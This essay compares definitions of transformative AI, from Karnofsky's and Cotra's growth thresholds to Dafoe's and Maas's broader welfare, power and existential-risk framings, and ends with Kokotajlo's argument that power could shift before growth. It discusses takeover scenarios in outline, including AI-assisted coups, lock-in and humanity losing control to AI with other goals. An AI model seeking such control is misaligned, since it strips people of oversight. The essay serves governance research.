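# Should military, political, lock-in and catastrophic effects count as transformative AI impact?

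## What does it mean to define transformative AI by its impact?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that causes a change comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky (2016) gave the term this meaning in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, as the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy prepared to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. Forecasters have since tried to predict when it will arrive, and economists have built a research program around it, but they do not all mean the same thing by the term. Some would say transformative AI has arrived once world output grows several times faster than before. Others would also accept a large enough change in who holds power, how well people live, or whether they survive. Whether a war-winning weapon, a dictatorship that nobody can dislodge, or a global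 catastrophe should count depends first on what kind of definition this is.

### Capability and impact

Most names for advanced AI describe what a system can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, and superintelligence means a mind far better than a human's at nearly everything. Testers could in principle check for either in a laboratory, before the system is used in the outside world. A definition by impact covers any AI that causes the specified change, whether it is one program or thousands, conscious or not, and good at everything or only at a few things that matter.

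That openness was deliberate, as Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI forecasts at Open Philanthropy, explained in the podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021). The aim was to name what could go very well or very badly about AI without first settling whether it would be a single unified program or whether a machine can love. Filan worried that people who use such a definition might not know what they are working on. Cotra agreed that the definition was not concrete. For planning, Cotra and colleagues had more specific scenarios in mind, often one deep learning model, or a cluster of similar ones, that automates enough tasks to speed up the whole economy.

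If transformative AI is defined by its impact, an AGI that its makers kept in a vault would not count, because it would change nothing. A system could also be transformative without being AGI. Karnofsky imagined systems that lack many ordinary human abilities but can read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did.

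Capability definitions also have problems. One popular kind requires machines to be able to take over some share of human tasks, say 80%, but the list of human tasks keeps changing. The economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) point out in their draft research agenda, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, that machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of what people did in 1800. A forecaster can avoid this problem by using the list of tasks from a fixed date.

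Definitions of "transformative AI" may describe either its impact or what the machines can do. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies the term to algorithms that let machines do every economically valuable task better than people. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek recall asking the speakers at a 2025 conference to assume something like a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. It means millions of systems at or above the level of the brightest people, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Both papers are describing what machines can do. A forecast of when such machines will exist can therefore give a different date from a forecast of their impact without the two disagreeing, since a capable machine takes time to change an economy and might never do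 so.

### Karnofsky's two definitions

Karnofsky offered a rough definition and a detailed one. Under the rough one, AI counts as transformative if it sets off a transition at least roughly as significant as the industrial revolution or the agricultural one. He picked those two because he believed both had brought "fundamental, permanent changes in the nature of civilization", which is a broader reason than economic growth.

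Most readers took the comparison with the industrial revolution too lightly, partly because of talk about a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. Open Philanthropy later published a clarification with charts of six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed far more in the transition that followed the industrial revolution than they did with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. The world wars killed tens of millions of people and changed the global balance of power, but they still fall well short on these charts. Anyone who wants to count military shocks as transformative therefore has to accept a very high bar or argue that these six measures are the wrong ones.

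Since the rough definition leaves so much to judgment, Karnofsky added the detailed one. Under it, AI is transformative if it fits "one or more" of three descriptions:

- **Science.** AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, without human help, in developing some other technology, and that technology ends up with wide credit as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.
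- **Jobs.** AI systems could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of a human worker.
- **Surveillance and weapons.** Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology with AI at its center becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of a transition on that same scale.

The original concept was not purely economic, because meeting any one of the alternatives on this list is enough. AI could qualify through surveillance or weapons alone, without replacing office workers or speeding up growth.

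The item on surveillance and weapons still requires a transition of historic size, so not every alarming weapon counts. In a separate example, Karnofsky suggested that AI might dramatically improve surveillance by greatly reducing the labor of interpreting large amounts of data. Whether that would be transformative, he wrote, "would depend on the details of how it played out", but he did not specify which details. One government might use the technology to catch tax cheats, while another might use the same technology to end organized opposition permanently. His remark makes sense only if the effects determine whether the AI is transformative. It doesn't include a rule for judging those effects, so anyone who wants to count political and military effects has to supply one.

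The detailed definition also mixes capability with impact. Cheap, capable machines would satisfy the jobs item as soon as they existed, even if no firm had used them yet. The science item combines a present ability with a judgment that historians would make much later. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one.

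He later gave an even looser definition. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, describes AI powerful enough to bring about a "new, qualitatively different future", then concentrates on PASTA, his name for AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Other authors require less change. *Beyond the AI Hype*, from the Centre for Future Generations, lists several definitions, the least demanding of which requires only a modest reorganization of industries. Governance researcher Allan Dafoe's wording, "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", falls somewhere in the middle.

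### From a revolution to a growth rate

Something "comparable to the industrial revolution" is hard to forecast without a number. Cotra took one from economic history for a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*. Gross world product (GWP), the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year, grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. By analogy, Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster than it does now if people used it wherever it was profitable. The world economy grows at 2% to 3% a year, so the definition requires growth of 20% to 30% a year.

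Output that grows at a steady annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. That is about 23 years at 3% growth (0.693 / 0.0296) and about 2.6 years at 30% (0.693 / 0.262).

| Annual growth | Years to double | Output after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 14.2 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |

Cotra described the same idea to Filan in terms of doubling times, with the world economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Ten years of ordinary growth make the world about a third richer, while ten years at 30% a year would bring roughly as much growth as the previous nine decades.

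*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) sets a similar threshold, with the useful refinement that world output in a given year must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 60 and the recovery raised it to 84 a year later, that 40% growth would not count, because 84 is still below the old peak.

Economists have settled on a different quantity and a lower bar. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, work with total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs taken together, or roughly the part of growth that extra workers and extra machines do not explain. According to the summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they define transformative AI as AI that increases the growth of this productivity by at least 3 to 5 times the historical averages. (It is a little odd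 to give a range for a minimum. An AI boom that multiplied productivity growth by four might or might not qualify.)

A wide range of outcomes would be transformative by the economists' definition but not by Cotra's. If past productivity growth was about 1% a year, the economists require 3% to 5%. In the standard growth model, long-run growth in output per worker equals productivity growth divided by one minus capital's share of income. If that share is a third, output per worker grows 4.5% to 7.5% a year. No rich country has sustained that for long, but it is far below Cotra's 20% or 30%. The calculation assumes that capital's share stays constant. AI that replaces workers could well raise it, so the gap may be smaller than these figures suggest, though it would still be wide.

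Over the same years, the comparison with the Industrial Revolution became explicitly economic. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025) presents transformative AI as technology that could bring "economic change comparable to the Industrial Revolution", but faster and wider. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) announced a statement by economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates. In the text printed by Forbes (2026), they warn of a transformation of the economy "larger than the Industrial Revolution".

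These economists treat a shift in power as a possible effect of transformative AI, not as a criterion for calling AI transformative. Their 2025 agenda names nine "Grand Challenges", including decision-making power, geoeconomics and safety, and one of the questions under geoeconomics is how transformative AI will reshape deterrence and the balance of power among states. A weapon that overturned the military balance without changing productivity could fit Karnofsky's item on surveillance and weapons if the upheaval were large enough, but it would not meet the economists' definition however large the upheaval.

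### Realized, potential and counterfactual impact

Two people who both set the threshold for transformative AI at 30% growth can still disagree about whether that growth has to happen. They might mean realized impact (what AI has done), potential impact (what it could do), or counterfactual impact (what it would do if people used it wherever it was profitable).

If a company built a system able to run most of the world's offices and laboratories, and governments banned it the same week, its realized impact would be close to nothing. The system would still be transformative under Cotra's test, which assumes that it is used wherever that would be profitable, even if actual economic growth stayed at 3% forever. It would not qualify under Karnofsky's rough definition, because a system that nobody may use would bring about very little change.

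In a report for Open Philanthropy on how fast AI might go from useful to fully capable, Tom Davidson estimates impact that has not happened yet. He says AI "could readily" perform a task if organizations would profit from making the necessary changes and could finish them within a year if they made it a priority. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it goes to labor. AI that could readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks would therefore add roughly $10 trillion a year if firms deployed it wherever that was profitable. This gain need not appear in economic statistics when AI reaches that capability. Davidson concedes that growth rates are easier to measure, but bottlenecks may hold growth back while capabilities advance quickly, which is one reason some forecasters call growth a poor proxy.

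An impact could become settled generations before people feel it. In a footnote to its clarification of the industrial revolution comparison, Open Philanthropy suggests that by 1810 the revolution's eventual effects may have been all but guaranteed, although most of them had not happened. It similarly saw a decent chance that AI developments within a few decades would leave an impact of that size more or less "locked in", with the impact itself to follow. Potential and realized impact are also hard to separate in the case of weapons, because a state that could win any war may get what it wants without fighting one.

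### Criterion and proxy

A criterion determines what a word means, and a proxy is something people measure in place of the criterion because it is easier to observe or predict.

Cotra's forecast uses several layers of proxies for transformative impact. It starts with an impact as profound as that of the industrial revolution, which it quantifies as tenfold growth. Because growth under full profitable use is very hard to predict, Cotra asked when somebody could afford the computation to train a single model that would produce that growth if it were copied and used everywhere. Cotra had in mind a virtual worker who does remote jobs about as well and as cheaply as a person, and thought this would be sufficient for a transformation, though not quite necessary. The forecast date is when that training run becomes affordable. Cotra told Filan that transformative AI might come sooner, if many specialized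 models did the job together, or later, if data and training environments ran short. The estimate of the computation alone spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

Whether growth is itself the criterion or only a proxy matters much more. Suppose an AI-assisted coup gives one group permanent control of the world but leaves economic growth at 3%. If growth is the criterion, this is not transformative AI, however important the coup is. If growth is a proxy for a change as deep as the industrial revolution, the coup may be a case where the proxy fails, and we have to judge the depth of the change directly.

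Cotra's own account favors the second reading. It describes tenfold growth as an "operationalization" meant to point at what could be "intensely good or intensely bad" about AI. The economists lean the same way in their 2024 draft. They treat their indicators as partial views of social welfare, in which they include health, happiness and meaning, and they doubt that any single indicator will mark a sharp boundary. Agrawal and colleagues also summarize a chapter by Coyle and Poquiz on how output statistics miss free digital goods and improvements in quality. Still, the more people use a proxy, the more they treat it as the definition. An answer to "when will growth reach 30%?" only gives a date for growth, even if the person asking wanted to know about something broader.

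### Change for the better or the worse

A definition can specify whether the change must be good or bad, or it can leave this open. Karnofsky's two definitions leave it open, since they require only that the transition be large. The Alignment Forum wiki entry *Transformative AI*, by plex, Yaakov T and Worley, includes effects on humanity's well-being through the global economy, state power and international security, and also doesn't specify whether they must be good or bad.

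Growth tests are harder to classify. They count growth whether or not it does anyone any good, so an economy that expanded by 30% a year by building weapons would pass, and so would one whose owners kept all the proceeds. But they require output to rise. AI that halved world output would have changed the world enormously and would still fail every growth test described above, and under the rule about previous peaks even a rapid recovery would not count. That rule suits a study of growth but fits Cotra's stated purpose less well, since the intensely bad outcomes include some in which the economy shrinks. The industrial revolution is also a difficult yardstick for these outcomes, because it is known for eventually making people much richer and healthier. Anyone who wants to call a disaster "as large as the industrial revolution" first has to decide which of those gains the disaster must undo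 and for how long.

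## Which definitions count wealth, power and welfare?

Researchers in AI governance have tended to define transformative AI more broadly than economists do. Many of the outcomes that worry them, such as a permanent surveillance state or a nuclear war, would show up in growth statistics as a fall or not at all. In *AI Governance*, a research agenda for what was then a new field, Allan Dafoe (2018) defined transformative AI as advanced AI that "could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". Later authors have either borrowed this definition or argued with it.

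The agenda concentrates on extreme risks because, Dafoe argued, people often need to anticipate risks earlier than opportunities, markets are less likely to deal with risks, and many people mind losses more than they value gains. But the definition covers radical falls in welfare as well as radical rises.

### Dafoe's definition, word by word

Dafoe's definition joins the three changes with "or", so any one of them is enough. An AI system that made everyone on Earth five times richer would be transformative even if every government stayed in place. So would a system that let a handful of rulers end elections across half the world, even if incomes didn't change.

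"Power" can mean how much people can do altogether, which engines and antibiotics increased. It can also mean how much some people can make others do, in which case one side's gain is usually another's loss. Dafoe's examples mostly concern power over others, so AI could meet the definition even if humanity as a whole became no more capable.

The phrase "could lead to" makes this a definition by potential impact. A system able to rig every election in the world would count as transformative even if its owners never used it. This suits a field that aims to prevent such uses, because a definition by actual impact would exclude disasters that people averted. But "could" sets no minimum probability, and it's hard to think of a very capable system that couldn't lead to a radical shift in power through some chain of events. Cotra's growth test avoids this problem by assuming profitable use. Dafoe's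 definition has no equivalent condition for power, and it isn't obvious what that condition would be, since the most dangerous uses tend to be ones that nearly everyone except the user wants to stop.

"Advanced" doesn't narrow the definition much either. Dafoe explains it in a footnote as substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than the systems of 2018. AI passed that level years ago, so the threshold depends on the word "radical".

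In another footnote, Dafoe observed that people were using "transformative" for changes of very different sizes, from the "mundane reorganization of industries" to changes on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, as in Karnofsky's rough definition. Dafoe proposed calling the largest "revolutionary impacts". Dafoe's own definition of "transformative" covers impacts of intermediate size and larger, so it sets a lower bar than Karnofsky's.

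Dafoe warned that if the concept is widened, researchers may lose sight of the most important impacts and spread their efforts too thin. But most people who discuss the effects of AI are not discussing revolutionary ones, and a wider concept lets governance researchers learn from that conversation and contribute to it. Dafoe also thought that a wider concept would keep researchers alert to developments that start small. The first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people. Even inventors misjudge such developments. In 1901, two years before building a working airplane, Wilbur Wright told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years.

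The point about small beginnings seems to me a better argument for a wide research agenda than for a wide definition.

 Someone can watch an early steam engine very closely without saying that it has already changed the world.

### Routes to a change in power

Dafoe lists many ways AI could be transformative. Some concern wealth and welfare, since AI could greatly improve health and incomes, or upend employment and widen inequality. Much of the list concerns power. AI could strengthen authoritarian governments by giving states new tools of repression and control, but it could also make democratic decisions more effective and officials more accountable. In world markets, governments increasingly treat AI as a strategic industry and put public money behind national champions.

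The longest part of Dafoe's list covers conditions of international security that AI could alter. These include a state's confidence that it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after a surprise attack, and the balance between offense and defense. AI could also change how easily a crisis escalates, how efficiently states negotiate, whether they can monitor one another without giving up their secrets, and how well they can predict the future balance of power. Some of these changes, such as better negotiation and monitoring, would be mostly good because they would make war less likely, but they too could be transformative if they went far enough.

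Dafoe adds a difficult case, in which governments might come to believe that AI offers huge military or economic advantages. That belief alone could lead them to take over AI development from companies, start a massively funded race and undermine the liberal economic order. Power would then have shifted on a large scale before any AI system had done anything remarkable, and it is debatable whether AI "led to" that shift. A growth test largely avoids this question, because a belief that AI will raise output doesn't by itself produce growth of 30% a year.

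Four years later, Dafoe used stronger wording in *AI Governance*, a handbook chapter that shares the agenda's main title. The 2018 introduction described changes "comparable to the nuclear revolution or even the industrial revolution". In the chapter, he writes that AI could transform welfare, wealth "and" power to an extent "greater than" either. This is a prediction about the coming decades and doesn't replace the definition. A few pages later, he quotes both Karnofsky's wording and the 2018 wording as definitions in use. Read literally as a definition, the new sentence would set a much higher bar, since all three would have to change, and by more than they did in the industrial revolution.

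The nuclear benchmark appears in both texts, which suggests that Dafoe wanted to count effects on power. Nuclear weapons matter because they changed relations between great powers, not because they raised incomes. The words "or even" in the 2018 version suggest that Dafoe ranked the nuclear revolution below the industrial one.

### Irreversible, broad and extreme

In *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) objected that "radical" is vague and that defining transformative change as radical change is close to circular. They thought that definitions which name the industrial revolution avoid this problem. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) had given one such definition, describing systems whose long-term impacts "may be as profound as the industrial revolution". Dafoe had therefore used two quite different thresholds within about a year.

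Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone looked at past technologies to work out what makes a change transformative. In the revised version of their paper they use three properties:

- The change is practically irreversible: no motivated group could undo it, even with the will, the knowledge and the resources.
- It is broad, which means that it affects most of the important aspects of life and society.
- It is extreme, so that it radically alters the measures people use for human progress and well-being, or reverses trends that had seemed impossible to reverse.

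They require the first two for transformative AI and add the third for change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. One of their own examples, the QWERTY keyboard, shows why irreversibility alone can't be enough. It dates from an 1878 patent, and the world is now very unlikely to abandon it, even though many people think its keys are poorly arranged.

None of the three properties requires the change to be good. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone explicitly leave aside whether a locked-in path is good, and one of their aims was to draw attention to neglected harmful scenarios. The reversal of a trend is especially useful for judging harms. If AI returned life expectancy to its 1800 level, the change could qualify as extreme without being compared to the benefits of steam power.

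Requiring breadth is more likely to exclude military effects. The 2019 version of the paper counted drone swarms that transformed only the military as a low level of transformative AI. The revision treats any effect confined to warfare as narrow, however deep, including the effect of nuclear weapons on war. If AI let one navy find every hostile submarine in the ocean, the balance of power might change radically, which would be enough to meet Dafoe's definition. But the change would fail the revision's test of breadth if schools, jobs, families and courts carried on as before.

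Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone concede that the effects of autonomous weapons or surveillance might extend beyond warfare or policing. They say mass surveillance could irreversibly strengthen authoritarian governments against dissent, and that whether this happens depends more on politics than on technology. Whoever can win any war or silence any opponent can also decide many other things, including what schools teach and who owns what. An irreversible change in power will therefore probably become broad if it lasts long enough. The same event could look narrow in its first year and broad a generation later, so a forecaster who uses this test also has to say when to apply it.

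### Existential risk and effects that last

Other governance researchers have included catastrophe in their definitions. In 2022, Matthijs Maas, who works on AI law and governance, used a working definition that covers AI with "extreme and practically irreversible effects on the long-term trajectory of society". These include disruption comparable to the industrial revolution "and/or potential existential risks", meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential.

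This wording avoids having to compare human extinction with the spread of factories. However, a risk is already only a possibility, and a "potential" risk is one step further from happening. Two people could accept this definition and still disagree about whether transformative AI already exists, if one counts a system with a 1% chance of causing extinction and the other ignores anything below 20%. The date of transformative AI in this sense could be the date a danger appears, which might be long before any catastrophe, even if none ever happens.

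Maas also wrote the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a 2023 review that collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. It finds two advantages in terms based on social impact. They keep attention on what happens to society, without requiring agreement about which technical approach will succeed, and they let researchers learn from earlier technologies. It also finds drawbacks, including that historical comparisons can mislead and that people may recognize a system as transformative only after it has spread through the economy. Such late recognition is a serious problem for regulators, who would like to know before a company releases the system.

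Political harms could take even longer to confirm than growth. Statisticians publish output figures every year, but a year of observation can't show that a dictatorship is permanent, and a severe enough catastrophe may leave no survivors to confirm it.

A simple proxy can leave loopholes. The review gives the example of the Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s, which banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit. Similarly, a law that applied only once growth passed 30% would not cover an AI-assisted coup in an economy growing more slowly than that.

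Maas groups transformative AI with terms for overall social impacts, but lists decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others), stable totalitarianism and value lock-in under critical capabilities. This is a little strange, because a totalitarian regime is something that happens to a society, not an ability of a machine. The capabilities group does have a practical use, since it directs attention to dangerous thresholds that developers and regulators might catch early. The impact group contains one military term, "general-purpose military transformation", for the slow process by which technologies like electricity change armed forces through many inventions and higher industrial productivity. A military change of that kind would probably come with economic growth, while a sudden strategic advantage might not.

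*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) gives a fuller account of lasting effects, good and bad, though its aim is not to define transformative AI. It covers effects that would still matter to people in the far future, perhaps a century after the decision to develop or use a technology. An effect can qualify by making a global catastrophe, human extinction or a very long lock-in more or less likely, or by persistently changing how good the world is, as eliminating all disease would.

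Their survey covers five areas, and in each they found ways for AI to help and to harm:

| Area | A possible benefit | A possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Science | Treatments that slow or reverse aging | Easier engineering of dangerous pathogens |
| Cooperation and conflict | Better ways for states to make binding commitments | A faulty warning of attack that starts a war |
| Power and inequality | Growth that greatly reduces poverty | A small group that subjugates everyone else |
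| Epistemics (how people form beliefs and make decisions) | Earlier detection of disease outbreaks | Persuasion tools that destroy trust in good sources |
| Values | More deliberate human control over the future | Loss of that control to AI with other goals |

Clarke and Whittlestone thought the trends of 2022 pointed toward harm in conflict and epistemics, and they considered more extreme concentration of power a real possibility. They couldn't say whether faster science would be good or bad overall. They found it hard to tell a plausible story in which lethal autonomous weapons directly cause a global catastrophe, though they expected the spread of these weapons to raise the risk of one.

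In a footnote relevant to growth tests, Clarke and Whittlestone note that some philosophers and economists count speeding up development, including economic development, as a lasting effect in its own right. They found the arguments for this less certain and left it out of their survey. Elsewhere they point out that if Edison hadn't invented the light bulb, somebody else probably would have soon afterward, so it is unclear whether his work on it had any lasting effect.

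The same could be true of an AI boom. If AI gives people wealth fifty years earlier than they would have reached it anyway, it passes every growth test. This would matter enormously to the people who lived through those fifty years, but the world in 2300 might look much the same as it would have without the boom. So a growth criterion can count a change that has no lasting effect and miss one that does, such as a permanent coup.

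### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

Both the wide and narrow uses have continued. The Centre for Future Generations adopted Dafoe's definition for its report to European policymakers. It also restated Karnofsky's item on surveillance and weapons as AI that irreversibly changes power structures or security worldwide. The restatement is stricter than Karnofsky's item because it requires irreversibility, but looser because it drops the comparison with the industrial revolution.

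In 2025, METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI models, separated economic definitions of AGI from transformative AI. The economic definitions include $100 billion in profits and world economic growth of 10% a year. METR described transformative AI as a related concept that emphasizes societal change comparable to the industrial revolution. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) is broader, sorting possible transformations into economic, scientific, epistemic, power-related and roughly existential ones. Its examples include more centralized control of armies, stronger democracy and AI systems that might deserve moral consideration. The essay sets no common threshold for these transformations and allows them to vary in size.

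Other recent authors reserve "transformative" for economic effects. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) draws the same two historical parallels as Dafoe but assigns them to separate "lenses", using the Industrial Revolution to illustrate transformation and nuclear weapons to illustrate risk. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines transformative AI by what machines can do, as *The Economics of p(doom)* did. Although the 2026 paper is about inequality, its definition doesn't include changes in the distribution of income.

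Official language tends the same way. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the international report discusses loss of control over AI as a risk and effects on jobs as a "systemic" risk. Calling these effects risks doesn't imply that they are small, but readers can come to treat transformations and dangers as separate categories, and a forecast of "transformative AI" may then cover only the transformations.

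### What the industrial revolution changed

Setting a threshold for the wider definitions requires knowing how large the industrial revolution was in terms other than output. Open Philanthropy's charts use six measures from Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, a personal project that grew out of an investigation for that organization. The measures are life expectancy at birth, output per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy use per person, war-making capacity, and the share of people living in democracies.

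These measures match Dafoe's three categories fairly well. Life expectancy measures welfare, output and poverty measure wealth, and war-making capacity and democracy relate to power. Energy use could go under wealth or power. Some of the changes were enormous. Average life expectancy had perhaps moved by about five years over all earlier recorded history, then rose by about 36 years by 2000. World output per person, in 1990 dollars, never got far above $200 before 1800 and reached $6,539 in 2000. Less than 1% of people lived in a democracy in 1800, according to the dataset Muehlhauser used.

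Muehlhauser included war-making capacity among measures of well-being because he wanted a record of technological progress that went back thousands of years, and historians have unusually good evidence about war. He reasoned that a society able to fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly people and goods, and that one able to mass-produce chemical weapons can probably make fertilizer and penicillin too.

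This means that a rise in war-making capacity counts as progress. If AI led to a vast arms build-up, the measure would go up, just as it would if people lived longer or earned more. It is also a poor guide to military balance. The scores come from the historian Ian Morris, who estimated the strength of the leading society in the West and in the East at each date. If one Western state used AI to gain a crushing advantage over another, the Western score would not show that the loser could no longer defend itself, however much it rose. So although military power is among the six measures, they can't be used to judge whether a shift in military balance is large enough to count as transformative.

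The share of people living in democracies is more useful for judging political harm, because it can fall. It was close to zero before 1800, so a worldwide end to democracy would erase all the progress since then. Muehlhauser thought that global authoritarian rule could be a transformative change for the worse without killing a billion people. But the democracy measure depends on how researchers classify regimes, and it would miss a gradual transfer of control to a few companies or officials in countries that still held elections. Muehlhauser suggested that the share of people who are not enslaved might be a better measure of political freedom, but couldn't find the data to estimate it. There were also no long-run data on happiness or social ties, so AI that made people rich and healthy but miserable would count only as an improvement.

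A deeper problem with using the six measures as a yardstick for AI is that AI may not move them all in the same direction. They all turned sharply upward soon after 1800. Muehlhauser remarks that they could easily have moved independently, but since they didn't, nobody has to decide whether the industrial revolution was transformative on balance. In the 2022 chapter, Dafoe argues that the past two centuries favored workers and liberal institutions arguably because the new technologies depended on them, economically and militarily, and that this may not continue. If it doesn't, output could rise tenfold while the share of people in democracies fell to zero.

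The comparison with the industrial revolution doesn't settle a case like that. One option is to average the measures, but people would disagree about how to weight them. Another is to count a large enough change in any one of them, as Dafoe's "or" does. That seems better if the aim is to notice every very large change, because in an average an economic boom could offset a political disaster. It also makes it easier for AI to qualify, since a change in any of the six measures is enough. A strict version would require a change in one measure as large as the change that followed the industrial revolution, and some reason to think it will last.

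The definitions with the widest scope have the least precise thresholds:

| Source | What counts | Threshold | Does harm qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafoe, 2018 | Welfare, wealth or power | "Radical", which is lower than the industrial revolution | Yes |
| Dafoe, 2022 (a prediction) | Welfare, wealth and power | Greater than the nuclear or industrial revolution | Yes |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, revised | Most important aspects of life and society | Practically irreversible and broad; also extreme, for change on the scale of the industrial revolution | Yes, unless confined to one area such as warfare |
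| Maas, 2022 | The long-term path of society | Extreme and practically irreversible, including potential existential risk | Yes, by name |
| Clarke and Whittlestone (long-term impact) | Science, cooperation, power, epistemics and values | Still matters after about a century | Yes |
| Muehlhauser | Six measures of well-being and empowerment | As large as the change after the industrial revolution | Yes, if the measures fall |
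| Forethought | Economic, scientific, epistemic, power-related and existential change | None stated | Yes |
| *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* | What machines can do | Better than people at every economically valuable task | Harm plays no part |

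## Could AI shift power before it speeds up economic growth?

Counting political and military effects makes a practical difference only if AI can cause them without rapid growth. If power and growth always moved together, a forecaster could watch output alone, and a growth criterion would pick up every coup and conquest along with the boom. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that the two could come years apart and that power could well move first. (GDP, or gross domestic product, is the national counterpart of GWP.)

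### Two effects, two delays

Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues that forecasts should help people who hope to make AI safer know how much time they have left to do it. He therefore says the date to predict is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce AI risk. He describes it as a single day but expects a drawn-out loss of influence. The point of no return could come when a dangerous system goes into use, when the system finishes training, or years earlier, if less advanced AI has already sent events in a bad direction.

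The rest of the argument is about causes. Much faster growth would be an effect of AI capabilities, since Kokotajlo thinks the other candidates, such as fusion power and space mining, are unlikely to do the job within about twenty years. A point of no return brought on by AI would be an effect of AI capabilities too. But the abilities that speed up an economy may not be the ones that let somebody take control, and each effect takes its own time to follow. That gives two sums:

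- Growth date = date of the capabilities that raise growth + delay before growth responds
- Power date = date of the capabilities that shift power + delay before power shifts

The gap between the dates is the difference in capability dates plus the difference in delays. It is zero only if both differences are zero or they happen to cancel. Some made-up dates show how either effect could come first:

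| Case | Effect | Capabilities exist | Delay | Effect arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power first | Growth | 2029 | 5 years | 2034 |
| Power first | Power | 2030 | 1 year | 2031 |
| Growth first | Growth | 2028 | 2 years | 2030 |
| Growth first | Power | 2032 | 1 year | 2033 |

In the power-first case, power shifts three years before growth picks up, even though AI that could transform the economy exists a year before AI that could shift power. In the growth-first case, anyone watching growth has three years' warning before power shifts.

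Kokotajlo concludes that the burden of proof lies with anyone who expects AI to shift power and speed up growth at about the same time, who must show that the capabilities involved are closely related and the delays similar. This seems right, but it leaves open which comes first and by how much. If the gap were only a few months, growth would still be a tolerable guide to power.

A point of no return also isn't quite the same as a shift in power. Persuasion tools might give no one in particular control but still ruin public reasoning so badly that nobody could fix the problem of AI safety. A government could lose a war because of AI and regain its position ten years later. The two sums still apply to shifts in power, since they only assume that the two effects have different requirements and delays.

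The answer depends on how much growth counts as an acceleration. In a comment on the post, Kokotajlo put it at 9% a year or more, well below the 20% to 30% in Cotra's growth test. So power could shift after growth had become visibly abnormal but still years before AI counted as transformative under Cotra's test.

### Why power might move first

Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that the point of no return comes before AI speeds up economic growth. One reason is that new AI abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems and get cheaper later. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to do a great many jobs for less than people charge, but a political faction might find a single brilliant system worth a million dollars a day. In one of his scenarios, the first human-level AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, too much for nearly every employer.

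Cost alone could plausibly hold growth back by a few years, but probably not by decades. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient every year. At that pace, a cost of $10,000 an hour would fall to about $41 after five years (10,000 / 3⁵), and cheaper chips would bring it down faster.

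Diffusion is also slow. Firms have to design new products, test them, build factories and compete with established companies that paid for their equipment long ago. Wars and political struggles can end sooner, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Kokotajlo admits that many wars take longer, but he thinks the variation supports his argument, since he only needs some of them to be quick.

Regulation might also keep AI from changing the economy until AI is powerful enough to get around the rules. He credits this reason to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, a short forum post, gives housing and medicine as examples of industries where governments might block AI. The post also suggests that the same barriers would probably not stop people from using AI for safety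 research. Very strong AI might then do useful work without making everyone rich.

Finally, rival superpowers might keep their best AI research off the market. Even if the technology could accelerate growth, it wouldn't then do so, because nobody could buy it.

These reasons don't all count equally against every growth test. Bans, secrecy and slow adoption hold back realized growth, but they don't affect the result of Cotra's test, which assumes AI is used wherever it is profitable. High cost is a problem even for this better-designed test, because a system too expensive to replace workers has few profitable uses. Kokotajlo also raises the possibility that the skills needed in politics or war are easier to develop than those needed to speed up the entire economy, which would be a problem for Cotra's test too.

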